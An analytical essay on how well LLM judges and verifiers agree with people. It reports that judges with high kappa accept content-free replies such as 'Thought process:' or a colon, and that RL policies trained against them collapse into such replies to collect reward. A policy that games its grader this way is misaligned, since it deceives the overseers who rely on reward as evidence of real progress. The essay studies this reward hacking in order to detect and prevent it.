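These numbers don't fit together. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a percent agreement of 0.849. With chance agreement of one third, its kappa should be

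(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

and not 0.51. The gap would then be less than 8 points instead of 34. To get from 0.849 to 0.51 through the chance correction alone, chance agreement would have to be 0.69, which would require one label to account for over 80% of the items.

This is probably because the two figures cover different items. The paper excludes comparisons that people called a tie from percent agreement, but it mentions no such exclusion for kappa. A judge that nearly always picks a winner will get nearly all the human ties wrong, and these errors would lower its kappa without affecting its percent agreement.

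A simple model can test this explanation. If a judge never answers "tie" and chooses each position half the time, and people prefer each position equally often, then

κ = (2a − 1)(1 − s) / (1 + s)

where a is its agreement on the items that people didn't call a tie, and s is the share of human ties. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, s = 0 gives a kappa of 0.70, and s = 0.155 gives the published 0.51. So about 15 points of its gap would come from the chance correction and 19 from the ties. For the 21 judges, the share of ties needed to reproduce the published kappas ranges only from about 15% to 22%. Such a narrow range is what one would expect if the same tied items were lowering every judge's kappa. The paper's values for Krippendorff's alpha fit too, since they are slightly below kappa on MT-Bench, as they should be when people use the "tie" label more often than the judges do.

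The paper also says that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it. Chance agreement is 0.33 with three equally common labels and 0.66 with a split of 80%, 10% and 10%. With two equally common labels it is 0.5, and the gap between percent agreement and kappa equals the share of items on which the judge disagrees with the label. This explains why the average gap is much smaller, at about 10 points, on RewardBench, the paper's third benchmark. The researchers randomised the order of its responses, which balanced the labels, and the judges disagreed with those labels on about 9% of pairs.

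Percent agreement may leave out some items on JudgeBench as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher percent agreement there than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa, which shouldn't happen if both figures cover the same balanced set of pairs. The paper is still right to recommend reporting kappa, but subtracting 34 to 41 points from a percent agreement measured elsewhere would not give a reliable estimate of it.

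### Stable verdicts that depend on position

The researchers also ran 17 of the judges on the same pairs three to five times at temperature 0, with the responses in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, from April 2025, had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time, but reversing the order of the two responses changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also from April 2025, had a reliability of 0.988 on MT-Bench, and reversing the order changed 12% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 22% on JudgeBench.

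The paper measures position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favour the first response. Qwen 3 8B scores 0.192 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125, the two highest of the 21 judges. These scores are hard to reconcile with the swapping results. If Qwen always picked a winner, its score would require at least 38% of its MT-Bench verdicts to change after a swap, twice the reported share. Ties could explain the difference, because a tie favours neither response, which pulls the first response's share below 0.5 even when the judge has no bias. The share of verdicts that change after a swap is therefore better evidence of position bias. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 2% of their verdicts on JudgeBench, so not all judges have this weakness.

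## Why can a judge with high kappa accept a reply that contains no answer?

A judge can grade genuine attempts at a mathematics problem well and still accept a colon as the answer. A validation sample of only genuine attempts won't reveal this error. Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem when a policy collapsed during training, then measured how widespread it was.

### Ten replies with nothing in them

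The experiment used ten fixed replies. Four were a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were words or phrases people write before they start working: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". Zhao and colleagues paired each reply with all 18,252 questions from their five benchmarks and gave each pair to twelve judges, along with the reference answer. None of the replies contains an answer, so every YES is a false positive and the experiment needs no human labels.

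The table covers the ten judges that also have a published kappa with human annotators. The average covers all replies and benchmarks, and the worst case is the highest rate for any one reply on any one benchmark.

| Judge | κ with people | Average false positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
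| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.87 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Omni-Judge | 0.81 | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-32B have almost the same kappa, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted two thirds of the content-free replies, over eighty times the rate of Master-RM-32B. The training data for Master-RM-32B included content-free sentences labelled NO.

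Across the ten judges, a higher kappa goes only weakly with a lower false positive rate, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. This correlation depends on Multi-sub RM and the two Master-RMs, which share most of their training data. Among the other seven judges, a higher kappa goes with a higher false positive rate, with a correlation of about 0.4, though seven judges are too few to show a trend.

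The two remaining judges, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, have no published kappa with people, but both were right on at least 95% of VerifyBench. Their average false positive rates were 6.0% for o1 and 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, o1 accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as the answer to 37.3% of the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the questions in MATH, but to none of the general questions in Multi-subject RLVR.

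The specialised judges used their own prompts, so the table compares combinations of judge and prompt. The general-purpose judges all had the prompt that tells them to answer NO if a solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, but this was evidently not enough to keep them from accepting replies that contain no answer.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two judges on 1,000 responses from a small Qwen model, half of them correct, and then on content-free replies to 471 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B graded 98.7% of the ordinary responses correctly, and xVerify-0.5B, a small judge trained to return only a verdict, graded 98.5% correctly. Both figures correspond to a kappa of 0.97. Yet Qwen2.5-7B accepted the reply "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems, while xVerify accepted it on no more than 0.4%.

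### Too rare to affect kappa

In their human study, Zhao and colleagues prompted the answering model to explain its thinking, write "Therefore, the answer is" and then give a final answer. A sample produced this way will contain few, if any, responses without an answer.

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of ordinary responses and accepts 90% of content-free ones. If a share w of the sample is content-free, overall agreement is

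p_o = 0.95(1 − w) + 0.10w

The kappas below assume that half of the ordinary responses are correct and that the judge's errors on them are evenly split.

| Share of content-free replies | Percent agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 0.90 |
| 1 in 500 | 94.8% | 0.90 |
| 5% | 90.8% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 78.0% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.21 |
| All | 10.0% | 0 |

With 500 responses, kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.04. Around 12 of the 500 would have to contain no answer before this judge's kappa fell by that much.

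Replies that make no real attempt at the problem are rare in real samples. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 14 kinds of such replies, including lone symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct. They found 19, or about one in 9,200. At that rate, a random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of containing any.

A judge can also have a low false positive rate on ordinary wrong answers and still accept most replies that contain no answer. On VerifyBench, where half of the 2,000 responses are incorrect, Qwen2.5-72B gave 114 wrong verdicts. Even if all of them were false positives, it would have accepted only 11.4% of the incorrect responses there, whereas it accepted 66.8% of the content-free replies.

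### On content-free replies alone, kappa is zero

A developer who suspects this problem might test the judge on content-free replies only and report the kappa. That doesn't work. The human label is NO for every reply, so the human rate of YES, h, is 0. If the judge accepts a share j of the replies, it agrees with people on the rest, so

p_o = 1 − j

Chance agreement comes out the same:

p_e = hj + (1 − h)(1 − j) = 1 − j

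The numerator of kappa, p_o − p_e, is therefore zero, and

κ = 0 / j = 0

If a test set contains only content-free replies and human annotators reject them all, kappa is 0 for any judge whose acceptance rate j is above zero. It is 0 whether the judge accepts one reply in a thousand or 90% of them. If the judge correctly rejects every reply, kappa is 0/0, which is undefined.

Kappa measures whether the judge labels replies YES more often when people do, so it can't assess the judge on a sample where people never label a reply YES. Youden's J and the Matthews coefficient can't either, because both are undefined without some correct responses. Percent agreement was misleading on the lopsided samples earlier, but it is usable here because it equals one minus the false positive rate.

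Mixing in ordinary responses would give a kappa above zero, but its value would depend on the mix, as the table shows. The false positive rate for each kind of reply is unaffected by the mix.

### Do large judges solve the question themselves?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges may accept a colon because they sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. In the coin example, the judge would work out that the probability is 1/2, find that the reference is also 1/2, and output YES whether the response was a colon or a correct answer.

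Zhao and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis because they saw Claude 4 do it. They saw it only occasionally in other models.

At most, these judges fall back on their own solution when they find no answer in the response. A judge that always ignored the response would accept ordinary wrong answers as readily as a response containing only a colon, but Qwen2.5-72B rejects most wrong answers.

Even in that form, the hypothesis predicts that the wording of a content-free reply shouldn't matter much, because the question is equally hard whichever reply comes with it. But on AIME, a set of olympiad-level problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of questions and the Japanese word for it on 12.9%. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a comma on 0.3% of questions and "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 53.6%. Some phrases may prompt a judge to start solving while others don't, but that would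 be an additional hypothesis.

The other prediction is that judges should accept fewer content-free replies on harder questions, which they are less able to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate does fall, from 87.6% on GSM8K to 78.7% on MATH and 54.0% on AIME, as does GPT-4o's, from 21.5% to 17.5% and 3.6%. Llama-3-70B's rate rises from 83.4% to 87.7% and 89.1%. It had to answer with a single word, and it could not have solved nine in ten AIME problems without writing anything down. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate also rises, from 4.7% to 28.2%, although it is the model in which the behaviour was first noticed.

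### Taking the question away

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with two judges, leaving the question out of the prompt so that the judges could not solve it. The table gives average false positive rates over the ten replies.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
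| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

On mathematics, the larger judge's false positives nearly disappear. The hypothesis predicts this, but the result doesn't show that the judge was solving anything. The judge might have checked whether the reference looked like a plausible answer to the question, which is much easier than solving it and would explain the high rates for Llama-3-70B on AIME. Removing the question would prevent this check too.

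On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the content-free replies when it had no question to solve, so it can't have accepted them because it solved the question itself. Reference answers to such questions are often long, and the judge may have treated the explanation in the reference as the response, but nobody has tested this.

The layout of the prompt may contribute to a judge accepting a blank response, but it can't be sufficient. Zhao and colleagues' prompt puts the response under the heading "Solution Process", with the reference answer directly below it, so if the response is blank, the first answer after the heading is the reference itself. But the version without the question has the same layout, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted nothing on GSM8K with it.

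Leaving out the question doesn't always stop a judge from accepting a reply that contains no answer to a mathematics problem. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and a lone opening brace on 69% without seeing the question, even though they had instructed it to reject nonsensical answers. In Zhao and colleagues' version without the question, the same model accepted "Thought process:" on 12.1% of MATH problems and on none of GSM8K. The prompts also differed in other ways. Lyu and colleagues asked for a 1 or 0 in a box and let the judge write up to 1,024 tokens.

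So at least one other mechanism must exist. Removing the question is a simple change that often helps on mathematics, but a developer would have to test it with the exact prompt and judge in use. Without the question, the judge also can't recognise correct answers that depend on it, such as 45° for π/4.

### Letting the judge reason first

The best evidence for self-solving comes from an experiment that Zhao and colleagues ran to test whether more careful judging would help. They asked four judges to reason step by step, ran each five times and took the majority verdict. They concluded that this was an unreliable defence, but the pattern of results across the mathematics benchmarks is more informative.

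| Judge | Verdict | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Immediate | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | After reasoning | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | Immediate | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | After reasoning | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Immediate | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After reasoning | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Immediate | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
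| Qwen2.5-72B | After reasoning | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |

When the judges reason first, all four accept fewer content-free replies as the questions get harder, and on each benchmark the larger model in each family accepts more than the smaller one. We would expect this pattern if judges accepted a reply whenever they could solve the question themselves. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted 12.8% of the content-free replies on GSM8K without reasoning and 87.6% when it could work through the grade-school problems first.

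The wording of the reply also matters much less on GSM8K when judges reason before giving a verdict. With reasoning, Llama-3-70B's rates for the ten replies range from 96.1% to 97.0%, compared with 63.4% to 89.2% when it gives its verdict immediately.

The judge's ability to solve the question is probably not the only factor. Llama-3-70B, a model from April 2024, almost certainly could not solve 57% of AIME on its own. But the reference answer was in the prompt, so the judge could have worked towards it or accepted it after an unfinished attempt. The experiment changed both the sampling and the prompt, and its results don't include how often the written reasoning contained a solution. Counting those cases would be a direct test.

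The results suggest that judges that write out their reasoning often solve the question, but that immediate verdicts also need another explanation. Pairing a content-free reply with a wrong reference answer would test this further. A judge that had solved the question would answer NO because its solution would not match the reference, while a judge that accepted the reply for some other reason would often still answer YES.

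### When the reference contradicts the judge

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran part of that test with real answers instead of content-free ones. They took factual questions from four datasets, replaced each reference with a wrong answer, and told thirteen judges to grade against it. Each wrong reference came with two responses. The judges should have accepted the one that matched the wrong reference and rejected the one that gave the original answer.

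On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answer was replaced with a random answer of the same type. Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 92.7% to 35.1%. On another dataset, NQ-Open, Lee and colleagues report that the drop almost vanished when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given. The judges could evidently compare two answers, but their own knowledge interfered when it conflicted with the reference.

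This supports the first half of the hypothesis, that judges bring in their own answer, but it is less clear that they compare it with the reference. A judge that did so would notice that the reference was wrong and reject both responses, giving an accuracy of 50%, very close to GPT-4o's result. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy was only 35.1%, so it must have accepted at least 30% of the responses that contradicted the reference, presumably because they matched what it knew. A judge that compared the *response* with its own answer in this way would reject a reply containing only a colon.

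Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased the drop in accuracy on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points. This resembles the effect of reasoning on GSM8K, since the judge had more opportunity to produce its own answer in both experiments.

Newer models did better, and GPT-5, from August 2025, lost no more than 2.8 points on any dataset. This suggests that recent judges may also be less prone to self-solving, although Lee and colleagues did not test content-free replies.

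### Does a larger judge help?

Zhao and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The false positive rate was lowest for the 0.5B model, rose sharply at 1.5B and 3B, fell at 7B and 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B. The pattern was similar on all five benchmarks.

The 0.5B model rarely accepts replies that contain no answer, but its kappa of 0.10 shows that it is still a poor judge. A judge that mostly answers NO will reject a reply that is only a colon, but it will also reject most other replies.

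Zhao and colleagues explain each part of the curve differently. They suggest that the smallest model notices only literal differences, the 1.5B and 3B models react to loose similarities, the 7B and 14B models compare answers properly, and the largest models solve the question themselves. The experiment without the question gives some support to the last explanation. The others are guesses made after seeing the results, and few results could contradict an account that uses four explanations for one curve.

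The pattern doesn't carry over to other models. Llama-3-8B accepted 76.9% of the content-free replies and Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6%, so even the smaller Llama did far worse than Qwen2.5-7B. The pattern also depends on the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on 471 mathematics problems with a prompt that left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. When the reply was an empty symbol, the 7B model accepted 8.3% and the 72B model 0.4%. This reversal makes sense if large judges are vulnerable because they solve the question, which this prompt left out. However, Huang and colleagues did not test openers such as "Thought process:", so the 72B model's low rate may not extend to them.

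How a judge was trained seems to matter more than its size. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 18.9% of the empty symbols, while the general model of the same size accepted 0.4%. xVerify-0.5B accepted 0.2%, although it is as small as the Qwen model that could hardly judge at all. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its training as a classifier and to its returning a verdict directly, with no intermediate text for a misleading response to influence. But Zhao and colleagues' general-purpose judges also answered in one word, and several of them accepted most content-free replies, so the training is the more convincing explanation.

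Training that makes a judge more accurate can also make it more likely to accept a reply that contains no answer. Huang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B from a general reasoning model. Lyu and colleagues found that it graded ordinary responses better than the original model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 against 0.933. But it accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because only the trained judge's prompt included the question.

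### Newer judges

Zhao and colleagues tested judges from 2024 and 2025. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of their full experiment on the leading proprietary models of 2026, so their rates should not be read as estimates for those models.

Lyu and colleagues ran a partial replication on two open models released in 2026, with their built-in reasoning switched off and no question in the prompt. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the 471 problems and almost nothing else. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% but accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7%. The brace was not among Zhao and colleagues' ten replies, so a developer who tested this judge on "Thought process:" alone would have found little wrong with it.

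Averaging over several replies can also hide a fault like this. Huang and colleagues' figure of 8.3% for Qwen2.5-7B is an average over different empty symbols. When Lyu and colleagues tested the opening brace separately with the same prompt, the same model accepted it on 69% of problems.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) includes a smaller check of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from August 2025, which graded correct, incorrect and empty answers to questions from three benchmarks. It judged every correct and incorrect answer correctly but accepted three empty ones (two out of 30 on AIME and one out of 30 on MATH), though these numbers are small.

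Accepting a reply that contains no answer usually does little harm in ordinary benchmarking. If one response in 9,200 is content-free, a judge that accepts it raises the score by about 0.01 percentage points. Blank responses are the main exception, because they can come from a technical failure or from a model that runs out of tokens before answering. Llama-3-70B accepted a blank on 95.1% of AIME questions, so as a judge it would add nearly five percentage points to the score of a model with 5% blank responses. A program can prevent this by marking blank responses incorrect before they reach the judge.

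## What happens when a model is trained against a judge that agreed with people?

A judge that accepts "Thought process:" as a correct answer does much more harm in training than on a benchmark, because every update makes the model more likely to produce responses the judge accepts. A reply too rare to appear in the validation sample can become most of what the model writes.

Suppose a policy answers 40% of questions correctly. Its judge gives the wrong verdict on 5% of genuine attempts, whether correct or incorrect, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.90. But the judge also accepts 90% of content-free replies. A genuine attempt then earns an average reward of 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41, while a content-free reply earns 0.90. Training therefore moves the policy towards content-free replies:

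| Share of content-free replies | Average reward | True accuracy | Judge's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.46 | 36% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.66 | 20% | 58% |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.4% | 89% |

The judge is the same in every row. Its false positive rate rises because the policy's wrong responses change. Genuine attempts would receive more reward than content-free replies only if the policy answered over 94% of the questions correctly.

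A policy can learn only from the replies it samples, but it samples many. At Lyu and colleagues' rate of one non-attempt in 9,200 responses, each of Huang and colleagues' training batches of 8,192 would contain about one. If the judge accepts the non-attempt and rejects the other seven responses to the same question, the non-attempt receives an advantage of about +2.6.

### The run that ended in "Thought Process:"

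Zhao and colleagues discovered content-free replies during a training run of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions collected from the web, with four responses to each question and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. As training progressed, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the original, rose sharply. A small penalty on this divergence in the training objective did not prevent the collapse.

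Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions from the same source. It replied to 94.26% with "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The thirteen replies they list account for over 99% of the outputs, and none contains an answer. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training had gone well.

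This judge had a kappa of 0.88 with people. The responses in that validation sample came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a sibling of the model that collapsed, but the problem was that they were unlike those the policy wrote by the end of training.

Zhao and colleagues describe only one collapsed run, which they plot beside another that did not collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that half of another research group's training runs against a judge also collapsed, mostly to empty outputs.

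### Random errors do much less damage

Other researchers have trained models on far less accurate rewards with little loss in performance. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. This tolerance depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions.

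Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain mathematically why random errors can do so little harm. On average, a correct response earns J more than an incorrect one, where J is Youden's J. Group relative policy optimisation divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantage of correct over incorrect responses is J/σ. If p is the share of incorrect responses and η the learning rate, then in their simplified model

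dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

As long as J is positive, p falls towards zero, and the errors affect only how fast it falls. If J is zero, the policy doesn't improve, and if J is negative, it comes to produce mostly incorrect responses. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary at J = 0 when they trained a 3B Qwen model to write Python with randomly corrupted rewards.

The slowdown can still be large. In the model, late in training, cutting the share of incorrect responses tenfold takes about ten times as many steps if the judge rejects some correct responses, but only about three times as many if it rejects none. Training runs have a fixed budget, so a delay can look like a permanent loss. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored between 14.6 and 16.0, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. The lower score came from the reward with more false positives.

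Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and reversed some of the test results that determined its reward. When each group of responses had a 20% chance of having all its results reversed, the model finished within one point of a model trained on correct results. At 30%, it finished about two points lower. These estimates are imprecise because each setting had few runs, and the 95% interval at 20% extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

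Reversing every reward in a group also reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times its normal value, so at q = 0.2 it keeps its sign and 60% of its size. Errors on individual responses do more harm. At a rate of 10%, reversing whole groups reduced the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing individual responses reduced it to 0.864. One likely reason is that errors on individual responses affect more groups. With eight responses per group, a 10% error rate per response leaves only 43% of groups without an error, compared with 90% when whole groups are reversed at that rate.

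On a balanced sample, a judge with a kappa of 0.90 makes fewer mistakes than these experiments introduced. If the judge's mistakes were random, the usual validation against people would be nearly enough for training.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, which they point out does not represent a judge's persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30B judge and 0.704 with a 4B judge. These are single runs, and the judges differed in both the number and the kind of errors they made, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

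### Errors that depend on the response

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compares random and systematic errors. In the paper, an error is random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct. It is systematic if that chance also depends on other features of the question and response, such as whether the response contains a particular word. A model trained against the judge can learn to use or avoid that word, but it can't learn to trigger a random error.

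Egashira and colleagues used sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check them perfectly. They added one type of error at a time to this program and trained two models for 500 steps. The table gives the models' true accuracy on new problems.

| Error added to the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
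| Accept half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Reject half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Reject correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accept answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accept any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accept any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three ways in which training falls short, including delay and plateau. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but reaches nearly the same accuracy. Most of the random errors had this effect, although OLMo finished well short when the program rejected half of its correct answers. Rejecting a format also caused only a delay, since the policy could switch to another format. In a plateau, accuracy improves and then stops too early. When the program accepted approximate answers, its false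 positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50, so nearly every response received the same reward and the policy had little to learn from.

The third outcome is collapse. Training with the "python" trigger lowered Qwen's score from 20.6% to 0.6%, while training with "Certainly" left it at 64.3%. The program accepted every response containing either word. The model trained with "Certainly" wrote "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum, usually correctly, whereas the one trained with "python" wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. For the sum above, which equals 79.637, it gave about −33.05.

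### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They calculate each response's advantage from its true correctness, A\*, and average it over the set S of responses that contain the trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S|) × Σ A\*(y), for all y in S

In the earlier example of eight responses, the two correct ones each have an advantage of about +1.73 and the six incorrect ones about −0.58. A phrase that appears in both correct responses and one incorrect one has a conditional advantage of +0.96, while a phrase that appears only in three incorrect ones has −0.58. Rewarding the first phrase therefore mostly rewards correct responses, while rewarding the second rewards only incorrect ones.

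To test this idea, they trained OLMo 51 times, each time accepting every response that contained a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
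| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. "Reason step by", a common phrase with a negative conditional advantage, led to collapse, and the model trained on it repeated its instructions over and over. The rarer phrase "let me verify" did almost no harm, and the trained model solved the problems without using it.

A rare phrase can die out even when the program always rewards it. Egashira and colleagues' explanation is that correct answers don't reinforce the phrase. The speed of learning probably matters too, because a policy soon answers most of these sums correctly, and from then on the phrase gets little more reward than a genuine attempt.

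This could explain why content-free replies took over in Zhao and colleagues' run, although they are rare and never correct. On harder questions, genuine attempts continue to receive much less reward than an opener the judge accepts, which gives the policy more time to find one. Openers are also easy to reach, because models often begin ordinary solutions with them and the policy only has to stop writing sooner.

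The same reasoning suggests that a judge is safer if it accepts a trigger only some of the time. When Egashira and colleagues had the program accept "python" responses with 80% probability, training was slow but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost normally.

### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

Before training, a trigger's false positive rate is roughly the share of wrong responses that contain it. In the table of phrases, "to the result" and "reason step by" are about equally common, but the training run for one ended at 0.68 and the run for the other at 0.02.

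Reducing a judge's errors can even make the trained policy less accurate. Egashira and colleagues restricted the rule that accepted approximate answers to those on one side of the correct value. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, but the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The narrower rule seems to have taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently, whereas allowing errors on both sides gave it no reason to prefer high or low answers.

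A very high initial error rate can also be fairly harmless. In one experiment, the program rejected every correct answer written in English, so the false negative rate began close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. OLMo got around the rule by adding repetitive English words that caused language-detection errors.

The outcome depends on the policy as well as the judge. A small instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger that ruined the other two models had no effect on it, which no one could have predicted by testing the judge alone.

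These are artificial errors on a simple task, and a real judge can have several weaknesses at once. But the delays, plateaus and collapses also appeared in repeat runs with three random seeds and in a 32B model.

### A better classifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch with real checkers. They measured each checker's precision and recall on fixed responses, then used some of the checkers to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

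DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model, was tested as a judge on fixed responses to DeepscaleR, the dataset used for most of the training. Its precision was 97.9%, but its recall was only 77.4%, partly because small models overthink easy comparisons. It was more useful in a hybrid, where it rechecked responses that the rule-based verifier math-verify had rejected and recovered about half of the correct answers among them.

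They then tried to improve the model by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that matched GPT-4o's. On responses the rules had rejected, its average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its average recall from 49% to 62%. The fine-tuned version would probably have done better in any comparison with human labels.

The table gives precision and recall on DeepscaleR, along with the results of training. The benchmark average covers six mathematics tests, including AIME 2024, and was 41.0 before training.

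| Checker | Precision | Recall | Benchmark average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 | 15.3 |
| Rules + general 1.5B model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 | 20.4 |
| Rules + fine-tuned 1.5B model | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 | 17.8 |
| Rules + General-Verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 | 18.4 |
| Rules + xVerify-3B | 99.2% | 97.7% | not reported | 21.7 |

The hybrid with the general model beat the rules by 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. Further training did not close the gap, so the rules' wrong rejections did more than delay learning. A policy can learn to avoid a format that the rules reject, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, but it gets no useful signal from questions whose correct answers the rules always reject.

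In the run with the fine-tuned model, the policy learned to write single symbols and gibberish. After about 450 steps, the reward rose suddenly while GPT-4o's score for the policy fell. The 55.6 in the table comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the later collapse.

The fine-tuned model caused the same problem on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, a harder mathematics set, the policy reached 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone and 60.6 for rules with General-Verifier. On general science questions, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's score after about 200 steps. The policy scored 35.9 on a graduate-level science test, slightly below its 36.4 before training. It reached 41.4 with rules alone and 45.0 with General-Verifier.

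The two 1.5B hybrids in the table differ by only 0.3 points in precision and 0.5 in recall, so these scores could not have predicted that one would fail. Huang and colleagues' tests with fixed nonsense replies did not clearly separate the two either. The general model accepted 24% of empty symbols and 21% of gibberish, while the fine-tuned one accepted 30% and 11%. They suggest that the general model has the same weakness but that their policy was too weak to exploit it.

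Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model accepted a lone opening brace 63% of the time and the general model 13% of the time, which suggests a simpler explanation. With the general model, a policy that answers more than about 13% of questions correctly earns more reward by attempting an answer than by outputting the brace. With the fine-tuned model, the brace often earns more, and the policy needs to find only one such symbol.

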